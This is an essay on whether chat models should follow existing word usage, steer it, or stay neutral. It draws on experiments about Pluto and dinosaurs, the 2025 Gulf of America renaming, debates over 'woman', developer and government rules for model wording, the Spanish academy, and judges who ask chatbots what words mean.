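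In a follow-up with 180 other people, Landes and Reuter tried to explain the difference. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Pluto's similarity to a typical planet at 0.45, and an eagle's similarity to a typical dinosaur at −1.17. Forty-nine per cent already agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, while only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Prior exposure may therefore have made the lesson about Pluto easier to absorb. Removing something from a concept might also be easier than adding something, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

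The Pluto result is encouraging for reformers, with some reservations. A quarter of the people who read the materials either didn't return for the second survey or guessed its purpose, and those who remained may have been more attentive than the comparison group. The median gap between the two surveys was only about five hours. Both concepts also came from science, where people expect experts to correct them, and few would accept a stranger's correction about "violence" as readily.

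It is also hard to say whether the participants changed a concept or merely learned a fact. Landes and Reuter illustrate the difference with France, whose longest land border is with Brazil because of French Guiana. People can know this and still think only of Paris and the French flag when they read "France". On one influential view, a concept consists of what comes to mind quickly and regardless of context. By that standard, the participants acquired a new concept of a planet but only a new belief about dinosaurs. Or they may have ended up with two concepts, like people who know that a tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook.

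Other psychological research suggests that old concepts often survive in this way. Developmental psychologists have found that scientific concepts seem to suppress everyday ones without erasing them. In *Conceptual control*, Fischer (2025) finds that competent thinkers using a new sense of a familiar word don't fully control the stereotypical inferences the word triggers. A person might sincerely accept that "violence" means only harm to people and still excuse too much on reading that a crowd that smashed windows wasn't "violent".

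### What chat models change in this debate

The developer of a popular chat model has more ways to spread a new usage than the reformer the sceptics mostly imagine, who announces a definition and hopes that others will adopt it. A model that edits people's drafts can do much of the correcting that Henne thinks a new norm requires. It also saves writers the effort of remembering the new usage, an effort that Koslow counts among the reasons proposals fail.

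That removes only part of the obstacle, because readers still have to understand the word, and a model that never explains its usage risks causing the confusion that Gibbons describes. Landes and Reuter's results also do not apply directly, since their participants read an open explanation backed by astronomers or palaeontologists. Shaping people's concepts without consulting them also raises the question of legitimacy. *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering* (Kitsik, 2022) treats it as paternalism even when the aim is to help.

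Spreading a proposal more widely doesn't make it better. A model could spread Haslanger's definition of "woman" just as easily as Jenkins's or a dictionary's. The difficulty of getting people to adopt new concepts has had one advantage, since concepts that speakers found useless usually died out. If a model kept using such a concept anyway, the concept's survival would no longer be a sign that people found it useful.

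Rudolph and colleagues argue that developers already engage in conceptual engineering whenever they remove bias from a model. They take a concept to include both a definition and a prototype, the typical example that comes to mind. A language model picks up prototypes from its training text as probabilities. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute". Later models avoid such blatant completions, but ChatGPT was still more likely to take "she" to mean the nurse in a sentence about a nurse and a doctor, even where that made little sense. A developer who corrects this changes the model's prototype of a nurse, and perhaps its users' prototype too.

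Training can also exaggerate a bias in the data. Rudolph and colleagues cite an experiment with a set of images in which cooking was about 33% more likely to involve women than men. A model trained on those images increased the disparity to 68%.

Rudolph and colleagues also argue that there is no neutral, "unbiased" state for developers to aim at. A developer could try to make the nurses in a model's output female as often as they are in the training text, as often as they are in real hospitals, or half of the time. The first is a way of following existing usage and the last is closer to shaping it, but all three require deciding what counts as bias.

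Whether this counts as conceptual engineering depends on what a concept includes. Someone who stops picturing nurses as women still applies "nurse" to the same people, so if a concept is only a way of sorting cases, theirs hasn't changed. The argument is stronger if a concept also includes what comes to mind by default, as it does on the view Landes and Reuter draw on. There is some evidence that a model can affect users in this way, since people's choices became more or less stereotypical after they read GPT-3.5's descriptions of men and women.

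### Testing a definition with a model

Models can also help with the earlier steps of describing and designing a concept. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), three models take turns attacking and repairing definitions of 20 concepts. One model might have to invent a realistic counterexample to the definition "to lie is to say something when you don't believe it's true." The next has to repair the definition without merely listing exceptions or switching to a different concept. The rule against switching concepts guards against the fault Strawson found in Carnap's method.

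In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen uses a model to test how a proposed definition would sort real cases. In October 2023, Allen gave GPT-4 a definition, the name of a person or object, and the summary of its Wikipedia article. The model had to argue from the definition alone about whether the case fell under the concept, and then answer "positive" or "negative". For each definition, Allen compared 100 answers with the labels in Wikidata, a public database. Half of the cases were labeled as belonging to the category.

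| Word | Source of the definition | Answers that conflicted with Wikidata | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Planet" | Astronomers, 24 August 2006 | 2 | 0.96 |
| "Planet" | Astronomers, 16 August 2006 | 3 | 0.94 |
| "Planet" | *Oxford English Dictionary* | 4 | 0.92 |
| "Woman" | Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms | 2 | 0.96 |
| "Woman" | Haslanger | 3 | 0.94 |
| "Woman" | *Oxford English Dictionary* | 4 | 0.92 |

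Some of the conflicts were informative. Under all three definitions of "planet", GPT-4 rejected an object that Wikidata listed as a planet, because its Wikipedia article described it as a brown dwarf. Allen thinks Wikidata was probably wrong. Allen also blamed Wikidata for five of the nine conflicts over "woman", all of which concerned the same two people. Because the model writes out its reasons, a philosopher can see whether the definition, the data or the model is at fault.

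The scores are much weaker evidence about which definition is best. They differ by only one or two cases out of 100, and agreement with an existing database measures only the first of Carnap's criteria, similarity to current usage. A definition meant to change usage should conflict with the database wherever the change applies. The database can also favor one definition over another. Allen counted transgender women among the women and transgender men among the others, which fits the Homosaurus definition, based on how people identify themselves, better than one based on being female.

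The near-perfect scores are a reason for doubt. GPT-4 classified 49 of the 50 planets in Allen's sample as planets under the definition that requires a planet to orbit the Sun. The Solar System has only eight planets, so at least 41 of those 49 fail the definition, read literally. Something similar probably happened with Haslanger's definition, which GPT-4 applied to 48 of the 50 women, although a short Wikipedia summary rarely mentions whether anyone has treated its subject as subordinate. In both cases the model seems to have used the ordinary concept despite the instruction to use only the definition. Newer models may follow definitions more strictly, but a developer who writes a new definition of "violence" into a system prompt would still need to check that the model applies it.

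## The case for following, for steering and for neutrality

Whether a developer should try to change what a word like "violence" covers is a moral question that tests on models can't answer. A reasonable argument supports each of the three policies, but each argument is much stronger for some words than for others.

### The argument for following

People understand a word because others already use it in roughly the same way. If a model uses the word differently without explanation, readers can come away with a false belief even when the sentence is true in the model's sense. Readers also haven't agreed to be taught a different usage when they ask for something like a news summary. If both points are right, a model should use words as its readers do.

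But readers don't all use words in the same way, so a developer has to decide whose usage to follow. So far, speakers of standard American English have benefited most from that decision. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig et al., 2024) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT replied to messages in ten varieties of English. When the messages were in standard American English, the replies contained 22% fewer of that variety's distinctive features than the messages did. The drop was 28% for British English and more than 84% for each of the other eight varieties, including Indian, Nigerian and African American English. Newer models may retain more of these features.

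Having the model copy each user's variety of English wouldn't necessarily help. When ChatGPT did so in the same research, native speakers judged its replies in the less prestigious varieties demeaning more often than its replies in standard English. Smith and colleagues warn that imitation can also reduce a way of speaking to a stereotype. But if a model never used these varieties, their speakers wouldn't get replies in their own variety, as speakers of standard English automatically do.

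Even standard English is partly the result of earlier steering. Smith and colleagues describe it as an abstraction that no real community speaks. Schools, editors and lexicographers promoted it for centuries. A model that writes "color" for an American follows a spelling that Noah Webster campaigned for.

The written record is also an uneven sample of how people use words. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, published on Schneier on Security, security researcher Bruce Schneier and historian Ada Palmer write that training text contains very little unscripted conversation, which makes up most of human speech. They compare this with the record from ancient Rome, where Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin and his work contains 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". Readers have concluded from these uses that Romans in general cared deeply about their republic,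 but they are mostly evidence that Cicero did. A model that learns from such a record follows the usage of the people who wrote the most.

Recent text adds a further problem, because models wrote some of it. Suppose that people use a word at rate r, and that training makes each model use it k times as often as its training text does. If a share α of that text comes from the previous model, which used the word at rate mₜ, the next model's rate is

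mₜ₊₁ = k[(1 − α)r + αmₜ]

Take k = 5 and α = 0.1, about the share of English web pages that the Pew Research Center's detector flagged in mid-2026. A model that learned only from human writing uses the word at 5r. The next model uses it at 7r, and later ones approach 9r. By then the training text contains the word at 1.8r. A developer who measured usage in that text would conclude that the word had almost doubled in popularity, although people used it no more than before and the whole increase came from earlier models' output. Developers filter training text and correct habits they notice, so the real error may be much smaller.

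Supporters of following can answer part of this. Their argument depends on readers understanding the text, so the speakers who count are its readers, meaning the user for a private question or the public for a press release. Developers can also measure how people use words without a model's help by studying writing from before 2023 and recordings of unscripted speech. But old writing goes out of date, and Schneier and Palmer expect large-scale recording of private conversations to raise serious privacy concerns.

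### The argument for steering

Existing usage can do harm. Until campaigners got people to apply the word "rape" to assaults within marriage, victims had more trouble describing what had happened to them. A chat model that followed usage at that time would have helped keep the word's meaning narrow. Models also influence people whether or not anyone intends it, as the experiment with cups and mugs showed. If a developer can't avoid this influence, it seems better to think about its direction than to leave it to the tastes of hurried raters.

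The weak point in this argument is the step from having influence to using it on purpose. Children may pick up their teacher's accent, but that doesn't entitle the teacher to replace their dialect. Developers can also reduce unintended influence, for example by having a model vary its wording or adopt the user's.

Steering also concentrates the risk of error. Suppose that anyone who chooses a new definition has a 10% chance of choosing a harmful one. If 1,000 newspaper editors choose independently, about 100 will choose a harmful definition, and their readers can compare it with the usage in about 900 other newspapers. If one developer chooses for everyone, there is a 10% chance that everyone gets a harmful definition. The average share of people who get one is the same in both cases, but if the developer chooses badly, people have no other usage to compare it with.

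The history of the word "rape" supports steering only if the developer is ahead of public opinion. A company in 1950 would probably have shared the prevailing views of the time, and could have used its influence to defend the narrow meaning against the campaigners.

Even a good definition can be criticized as epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with how people form their beliefs, without consulting them, in order to improve those beliefs. Kitsik objects that the reformer influences how people think instead of trying to persuade them. People can reasonably resent this even when the reformer is right. Kitsik treats their resentment as a reason against the practice, though one that other reasons could outweigh.

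The natural reply is that a model could steer openly, by saying that it uses "violence" only for harm to people, explaining why, and letting the user disagree. That removes much of the paternalism, but perhaps not all of it, because in the experiments with one-sided writing assistants, warning people about the bias did not stop their opinions from shifting. Openness also takes away much of the developer's advantage over other reformers, because people who can see a campaign can reject it, as most Hispanic Americans who had heard of "Latinx" did.

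### The argument for neutrality

When people disagree about a word because they disagree about values, data on usage cannot show who is right. Nobody has asked the developer of a chat model to settle such disputes for the public, and the model can often avoid them by reporting facts that both sides accept. It should therefore describe the facts, explain the rival usages where they matter, and let users choose their own words.

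Place-name databases, known as gazetteers, already do something similar. *Digital gazetteers* (2025) describes how they can store several names for one place, each with its language, origin and the level of confidence in it. They can include vernacular names, the ones people commonly use whether or not they are official.

A database can list names side by side, but a sentence usually has to put one first. After President Trump ordered the US government to rename the Gulf of Mexico in 2025, the newspaper group Gannett decided to use both names. Nieman Lab's *Trump wants news outlets to get on board with “Gulf of America”* (2025) gives two examples. One refers to the Gulf of Mexico and adds that the US government now calls it the Gulf of America. The other, from a Mississippi newspaper, mentions "the Gulf of America, more commonly known in the U.S." by its old name. The two sentences differ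 in which name they treat as the main one.

Giving both sides can also misinform. Some opponents of vaccination define "vaccine" so that it excludes the mRNA vaccines against COVID. If a model listed their definition next to the medical one without comment, readers might think that doctors were divided. A neutral answer has to reflect how many people use a word in each way and what expertise they have. Developers therefore need much of the same usage data to make a model neutral as to make it follow existing usage.

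Critics may still call a justified answer evasive. The American campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked six chatbots to name Israel's capital and complained that all except Grok "dodged" the question, in some cases by mentioning that other countries dispute Jerusalem's status. But many governments dispute it, and the user would learn less from an answer that left this out. The complaint would be fair if only a few people disagreed.

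### Four words under the three policies

The table applies each policy to a style word, a scientific term, a disputed place name and a contested word.

| Word | Following | Steering | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | Use it about as often as people do in similar text. | Avoid it so that people write more plainly, or use it so that it spreads. | No rival meanings to choose between. |
| "Planet" | Count eight if astronomers' usage decides, or nine if that of most readers does. | Count eight, and correct anyone who includes Pluto. | Say that astronomers count eight but many people still include Pluto. |
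| "Gulf of Mexico" | Use the name that most speakers use, which is still "Gulf of Mexico". | Use "Gulf of America" to help it spread, or never mention it. | Give both names. |
| "Woman" | Apply it as most of the relevant speakers do. | Apply one definition everywhere so that it becomes standard. | Name the characteristic that matters, or set out the rival definitions. |

"Delve" is the easiest case. It misleads nobody, so there is little for steering to correct, and there is no dispute to be neutral about. Following is the best policy, but the model has to match how often people use each word, as well as which word is most popular. If people write "look into" 95% of the time and "delve" 5% of the time, a model that always wrote "look into" would push "delve" out of the language.

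Following existing usage of "planet" could mean counting either nine planets or eight. Most of the people Landes and Reuter surveyed still had the older concept, which includes Pluto. But most speakers also expect astronomers to decide what counts as a planet, and would probably accept a correction from one. A model that counts eight planets therefore respects how ordinary speakers treat the word, even if it contradicts what they would say unprompted. It should mention Pluto, since a reader who learned nine planets at school may otherwise think the model made a mistake.

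That reason for deferring to experts has limits. Astrologers count Pluto as a planet and have no interest in the astronomers' ruling, so a model that explains a horoscope should use the word as astrologers do. Deferring to astronomers also means following how they use the word over the letter of their definition. For example, the definition covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, but astronomers also call some bodies around other stars planets.

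### The Gulf of Mexico after 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed the White House's *Restoring Names That Honor American Greatness* (2025), an order to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. It bound only federal agencies. In a Marquette University poll of 1,018 Americans the following month, 71% opposed the new name.

Most large news organisations kept "Gulf of Mexico", but for different reasons. The Associated Press, a news agency, said its readers around the world had to be able to recognise the name. The *New York Times* said it reflected "settled, common usage". The *Los Angeles Times* argued that an American president had no authority to rename a place outside US territory. If "Gulf of America" became the usual name in English, the *New York Times* would have to switch under its own rule, but the *Los Angeles Times* would not.

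Other organisations said openly that their choice depended on usage. The broadcaster NPR (2025) said it might change its mind if the new name became widespread. According to The Map Room's *Google Maps to Use ‘Gulf of America’* (2025), British maps will change only if the new name becomes the most common one. An analysis in October 2025 found that "Gulf of Mexico" was still more common in the news, and that its lead had mostly grown.

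The AP's decision mattered most, because many other publishers follow its stylebook. Poynter (2025), an American journalism institute, cites a figure of 45.5 million monthly users in 100 countries. The AP did not reject government names on principle, since it adopted Mount McKinley, the name that the same order restored to Denali, a mountain in Alaska. The Chicago Manual of Style's *Proper Names* explains that the AP treated the two cases differently because the mountain lies entirely within the United States, while Mexico also borders the gulf. The Chicago manual leaves the choice to authors and publishers.

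The White House responded by barring AP reporters from events. The AP sued, and the case is still before an appeals court. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab wrote that keeping the old name had already been the best choice and was now the only reasonable one, because switching would look like surrender. Until January 2025 "Gulf of Mexico" was an ordinary place name, but within weeks it had become a sign of a publisher's attitude to the government. A model that had classified the name as uncontroversial in 2024 would by then have been out of date.

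Unlike the news organisations, Google uses the official name in each country on its maps and shows both names to people in countries without a stake in the dispute. Apple did not announce a policy. For Daring Fireball's *Golfo del Gringo Loco* (2025), the technology blogger John Gruber asked readers in more than two dozen countries to check their phones, and their replies suggested that Apple showed only the new name in the United States and only the old one everywhere else.

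In August 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call Lake Ontario "Lake America". Cole (2026), in *Google's Calling Lake Ontario 'Lake America' Now*, reports that Google shows the new name to users in the United States and the old one to users in Canada. Google describes this as a long-standing policy of reflecting official sources, but the policy follows governments rather than speakers. New York's governor refused to use the new name, and the map service MapQuest refused to change its label.

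Following an authority can also help that authority. In January 2025, after Google had announced that it would change the gulf's name on its maps but before it had done so, the oil company Chevron began to use "Gulf of America". Crowley, Casey and Steel (2025) quote its chief executive in *Chevron Starts Using ‘Gulf of America’ in Nod to Trump*: "If Google Maps is using it — then Chevron is using it." Michigan Public (2025) reported that the White House press secretary defended the new name by citing the change on Google's and Apple's maps. But Bloomberg Law's *America or Mexico?* (2025) found that two other oil companies had not followed Chevron: ConocoPhillips still used the old name in its reports to investors, and Exxon Mobil was avoiding the new one.

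Chat models made the same choice as most newspapers. For *What is the name of the body of water south of Louisiana?*, the AI company Opper gave 11 models four possible answers, and all 11 chose "Gulf of Mexico". One multiple-choice question can't show what the models write in ordinary answers, where they could give both names. Their explanations also differed. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the executive order. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro called "Gulf of America" a "fictitious name", although Google's own maps showed that name to every American user, and Mistral Large 3 denied that the name was official.

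These models followed common usage correctly but described the dispute wrongly. A likely cause is that most of their training text was older than the order. For a general reader, the best answer is "Gulf of Mexico", with the US government's name added where it helps, such as in a story about the renaming. Someone filling in a federal form needs "Gulf of America", because the agency reading it has to use that name.

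Models sometimes side with a name that is familiar to Americans or Europeans even though others dispute it. Iran calls the water on its southern coast the Persian Gulf, and many Arab states call it the Arabian Gulf. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models whether "the Persian Gulf" was the correct description, and eight answered yes. That name is more common in English, but calling it correct endorses one side. A neutral answer would have explained who uses each name.

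### "Woman"

Most sentences that contain "woman" raise no dispute. If a user asks for a story about two women who open a bakery, a model can follow ordinary usage, and defining the word would be out of place.

Language models can't settle a question by following existing usage when the answer depends on a disputed definition. Some speakers apply "woman" according to sex and others according to gender identity, and each group thinks the other's usage is mistaken. A survey showing a majority for one usage wouldn't resolve the dispute, because the minority already knows it is outnumbered and still thinks the majority is wrong. By contrast, most people accept that others have the expertise to decide what counts as a planet.

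Steering is riskiest here. No definition has general support, even among feminist philosophers such as Haslanger and Jenkins. If a model applied one definition to every question without telling users, many would misunderstand its answers, and many who found out would feel that the company had manipulated them.

Neutrality works best, but the model can't always avoid the disputed word as it could with the broken bank windows. Suppose a clinic wants to invite people for cervical screening. "Women" leaves out trans men who need the test, if they don't regard themselves as women. "People with a cervix" is exact, but some women dislike it because they hear it as a refusal to call them women, and some readers may not know the word "cervix". Adding "including women and some trans men" helps more people recognise themselves, but implies that trans men aren't women, which is part of what the two sides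 dispute.

The model can still choose the wording that gets the right people to their appointment. When a rule already defines the word, the model can report it. For example, someone who asks whether she may enter a women's race needs the organiser's definition, whatever the model or its developer thinks of it. If someone asks what a woman is, the model can give the main definitions and explain who uses each one and why they disagree. Haslanger's definition belongs in an answer about feminist philosophy, but giving it equal space in a short general answer would exaggerate how many people use the word that way.

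### Testing mixed rules

No single policy suits all four words. One compromise is for the model to follow the user's usage and point out the rival sense when the difference matters. To decide when it matters, a developer could have the model check whether the correct answer would change if the word were used in the rival sense.

The rule handles many cases well. If a user asks how many moons the planet Pluto has, the model should say five without a lecture on whether Pluto is a planet, because the number is the same either way. If a user asks how warm the Gulf of America is in August, the model can use that name, because the temperature doesn't depend on it. But if a user asks whether a protest that caused damage was violent, the answer depends on what counts as violence, so the model should describe the damage and mention that people disagree about whether to call it violent.

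The rule handles other cases badly. If a user who still counts Pluto as a planet asks how many planets there are, the rule has the model answer "nine" and then mention that astronomers count eight. The model should give the astronomers' count first, so the rule needs an exception for words on which speakers themselves defer to experts. It also needs an exception for text that other people will read. A user may prefer to call Lake Ontario "Lake America", but a leaflet for Canadian tourists should include the name "Lake Ontario" so that they can find it.

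A greater danger is that a model will adopt the user's claims along with the user's words. Alali and colleagues found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language was used in the prompt. Changing the prompt's language shifted the models' positions more than any other method the researchers tried. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) warns that such answers deepen divisions between cultures.

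*Same question, different history* (2026) finds a related pattern in disputes over who invented something. Models name famous claimants almost regardless of the language of the question. They named the Lumières in 98% of French answers about cinema and 96% of answers in other languages. The gaps were largest for claimants from less powerful countries where English isn't the main language, whom models named more often when the question was in the claimant's own language. A model can call a territory by the name its user prefers, but it should give every user the same account of who controls the territory, who claims it and who recognises the claim.

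Users would soon stop reading flags if almost every sentence carried one. The model should therefore flag a difference only if the user would otherwise misunderstand something important or make a different decision. A flag also has to be accurate. Telling a user that "Gulf of America" is a fictitious name, for example, would be worse than saying nothing.

Another possible rule sorts words by type. A model would use style words as often as people do, defer to experts on technical terms, use the most widely understood place name, and stay neutral on contested words. This rule gives the right default for all four examples, but a fixed list would soon misclassify some words. "Gulf of Mexico" became contested within weeks, and "woman" is contested in some questions and ordinary in others. The model would have to classify each use of a word rather than the word itself, which it can do only when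 it reads the question.

Both rules allow a little steering. When a model tells someone who expected nine planets that astronomers count eight, it may change that person's concept of a planet, but it does so openly and on the authority of people the user already trusts to decide. A developer who wants to change what "violence" covers has no comparable authority to cite. The model could explain the proposed definition to a user who asks, and adopt it for the rest of the conversation if the user agrees.

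## Who gets to decide

Astronomers could redefine "planet" because most speakers defer to them on its meaning. No profession has the same standing over "violence" or "woman", but a language model still has to use these words. Developers, governments, language academies, judges and users all have some claim to decide how a model uses them. A claim is stronger when other people have good reason to accept the decision and can get it changed if they disagree.

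### Developers' written rules

Developers make the first decision because they train the model. They are also accountable for what it writes, so their claim to decide resembles that of a newspaper that sets its own house style. But a reader who dislikes one newspaper's wording can turn to many others. Juzek found that GPT and Claude overuse many of the same words, so switching between chat models offers less choice.

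In its constitution, Anthropic favors neutral terms and the normal meaning of moral words. The document dates from 21 January 2026, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Anthropic treats it as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and any narrower guidelines the company adds must not conflict with it. If staff wrote a guideline telling Claude to use "violence" only for harm to people, a critic could object that many speakers don't normally use the word that way.

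But only Anthropic could rule on that objection. The company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback while writing the constitution. It expects to consult specialists in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and many other fields for later versions, but it hasn't promised to take their advice. The constitution covers only the general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

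In its account of the Model Spec from 25 March 2026, OpenAI says that a model can adjust its default tone and style to suit a conversation without an instruction, but should give up its default objectivity only when a user, or a business building on the model, explicitly asks. OpenAI wants such a shift to be visible, so that the model's factual stance doesn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

Many word choices involve both style and objectivity. If a user asks how many rioters were at the bank and the model answers with "rioters", it matches the user's vocabulary but also endorses a description that the protesters would reject. By OpenAI's reasoning, the model should probably give the number of people in the crowd and leave the label out until the user asks for it. But Blevins found that ChatGPT readily repeats its users' words, at least in conversations with older models, so it could use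 the label without being asked to.

OpenAI doesn't want its own view of what is good for society to determine which instructions its models obey. That would put it "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It can't avoid this entirely, because most people get the default behavior. OpenAI accepts that decisions about what is helpful depend on values, and that greater intelligence doesn't settle them. A more capable model might have much more information about how people use "violence", but someone would still have to decide which use it should adopt.

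Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Outsiders can send comments, which OpenAI credits with many of the changes since 2024. OpenAI argues that a public text helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". This works for a specific rule, but a general commitment to objectivity gives readers less to check against. If ChatGPT started to describe crowds that break windows as non-violent, that commitment wouldn't help a reader work out whether anyone at OpenAI had intended it.

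OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't cover other companies' products. A business can give its chatbot a point of view, within safety limits, so its users may read wording that neither they nor OpenAI chose. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the Model Spec, it listed "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its aims, but a business that sets a point of view may have its own agenda.

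### The US government's rules on neutrality

Unlike a company, an elected government can claim to speak for the public, and voters can remove it. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 23 July 2025) required US agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the order, a neutral model doesn't manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

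Although the order requires neutrality, Trump takes sides in it on several contested words. He lists concepts that count as part of DEI when developers build them into AI, including "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism". Some researchers use "systemic racism" for patterns they try to measure, such as rules that disadvantage one group even when nobody applying them is prejudiced. Other people consider the term a political accusation. A model that explained both views would be neutral in the ordinary sense, but an official could read the list as a reason to object to its explanation of the researchers' view. Trump also uses "transgenderism", which many transgender people reject because it makes them sound like followers of a doctrine.

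The order does let developers intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, but only if the user asked for them or can easily find out about them. A company can meet the second condition by disclosing its system prompt, its specifications or its test results. It could perhaps have a model apply "violence" only to harm to people, as long as it said so. But a notice on a company's website does little to inform someone who reads "non-violent" in a summary and has no reason to look for it.

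Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, so the order covers only the models that federal agencies buy. It could still affect everyone else, because a developer that sells much the same model to agencies and to the public may find it cheaper to change the model's wording for both.

On 11 December 2025, Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, turned the neutrality principle into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He repeated the principle but left out the words "such as DEI". Every seller must provide basic documents, such as a usage policy and a description of the model, and a way for users to report biased answers. For some uses an agency may ask for more, including the system prompt's instructions for questions "subject to individual interpretation".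 It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. The instructions lapse after two years unless the budget office extends them.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that comes closer to a rule about wording. The model's default answers must not "intentionally embed partisan framing in generic informational queries" unless a user explicitly requests a perspective. Suppliers must test for bias and report the results if the department asks. If the department finds a serious breach and the supplier doesn't fix it, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

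One test the department recommends uses pairs of prompts that typically differ only in the political side they mention. A tester might ask for a summary of a protest at which left-wing demonstrators broke a bank's windows, then change "left-wing" to "right-wing". If the model calls only one crowd violent, it has treated the two sides differently. It passes if it calls both crowds violent or neither. The test can therefore catch favouritism, but it doesn't show which concept of violence the model applies or whether anyone chose that concept.

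The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, had more trouble writing its clause. Its June 2026 draft was stricter about neutrality than the one before, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. After two rounds of public comment, the agency cut most of the language on neutrality from the final version, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, was relieved and thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. In the final clause, the agency asks suppliers to make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity.

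But the agency kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but that an official could still use it to pressure a supplier. So outsiders did correct the government here, more visibly than they have corrected any developer's rule about words. They had a published draft, a deadline for comments and an agency that had to keep working with the suppliers.

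The Pentagon issued its own contract templates on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the accompanying memo uses "DoW", for Department of War, the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. Pentagon staff could reasonably ask a model to use the new name in their own documents, but using it without comment in an answer to the public would not be neutral, because it would favor the administration.

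### China's rules on generated text

China regulates the models its public uses as well as those the state buys. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or damages the country's image. Under these rules, a provider could hardly offer a model that called Taiwan a country, even if many of its users used the word that way.

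A technical document from early 2024 set numerical standards for meeting the rules. It called for a list of at least 10,000 keywords for screening content and two sets of at least 500 test questions each. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% of those in the other, which includes questions about Chinese history, culture and politics. Because of the second set, a company can't comply by having its model avoid every sensitive subject. The model has to discuss some of these subjects in acceptable terms.

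This is steering by law, which the state can apply to every approved service at once. The government published draft rules for public comment in April 2023 and softened them before they took effect, but Chinese users can't vote out the officials responsible. They also can't easily compare the official wording with different wording from a domestic model.

### The Spanish academy and the technology companies

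The Royal Spanish Academy has a narrower claim to decide. It has three centuries of expertise in Spanish, and schools and publishers already defer to it on spelling. In November 2019 it announced a project on Spanish and artificial intelligence with Telefónica, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter. The companies agreed to use the academy's dictionaries, grammar and spelling rules in products such as voice assistants and chatbots, and to follow its criteria for good usage.

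The academy wanted machines to use Spanish correctly and to encourage people to do the same. This would give it a way to apply its rules while people are writing, which most academies have lacked. Writers in 1815 had to learn that "cuando" had replaced "quando", whereas a model trained on the academy's rules can write "cuando" every time.

In 2025, Iker Erdocia, Britta Schneider and Bettina Migge analysed how the academy, which had set standards for people, began in this work to present itself as a guardian of the Spanish that machines produce. The new role makes the academy depend on the companies. It can advise Google on what good Spanish is, but Google decides what goes into its models and can check the result, while the academy sees mostly the finished product.

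The academy's standing is also weaker for some words than for others. Its members choose new members, and more than nine in ten native Spanish speakers live outside Spain. The academy partly addresses this by working with sister academies in other countries. For spelling, agreement matters more than which spelling is chosen, so few speakers lose much by accepting the academy's choice.

In October 2020 the Royal Spanish Academy listed "elle", a proposed gender-neutral alternative to "él" ("he") and "ella" ("she"), in an online collection of words under observation. It removed the entry within days, saying it had caused confusion. The academy had stressed that listing a word there didn't mean approving it, but readers treated the entry as a ruling, much as American newspapers had treated a dictionary's entry for "ain't" in 1961. If a chat model applied the academy's criteria to everyone's writing,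 it might replace "elle" where people had chosen it on purpose. The academy's expertise in Spanish qualifies it to explain how rare the pronoun is, but doesn't justify overriding those writers.

### Judges who ask chatbots what words mean

Court cases often depend on what an ordinary word covers. In 2024 an American appeals court heard a dispute between a landscaper, James Snell, and his insurer. Snell had installed a trampoline level with the ground in a client's garden, and a girl had hurt herself on it. One question was whether installing it counted as "landscaping". The court ruled for the insurer on other grounds, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a separate opinion suggesting that chat models could help judges find a word's ordinary meaning.

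Newsom had asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and both answered yes. He argued that such models are trained on a huge amount of everyday writing, can account for context, and are cheap and easy for anyone to consult. He acknowledged that they make things up and may not capture how people speak offline. Later that year, in a case about a robber's sentence, he asked three chatbots ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. The answers differed slightly but had the same core, which he found reassuring because people also vary in how they put things.

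If a court asked 30 people, it would learn how far 30 speakers agree, but asking three models ten times each mostly shows how consistently those models answer. Each model could repeat a mistaken definition ten times, and all three could share the mistake because their developers trained them on similar text.

Brandon Waldon and colleagues made a broader case against the practice in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It* (2025). They argued that several features of how companies design and develop chatbots invite accidental misuse by legal interpreters or deliberate abuse. The tests described earlier support their argument, since they showed that training on human preferences moves a model's vocabulary away from ordinary usage and that small changes in a prompt can produce a different answer. If a lawyer for the insurer had asked whether installing play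 equipment counts as landscaping, the answer might have differed from the one Newsom got.

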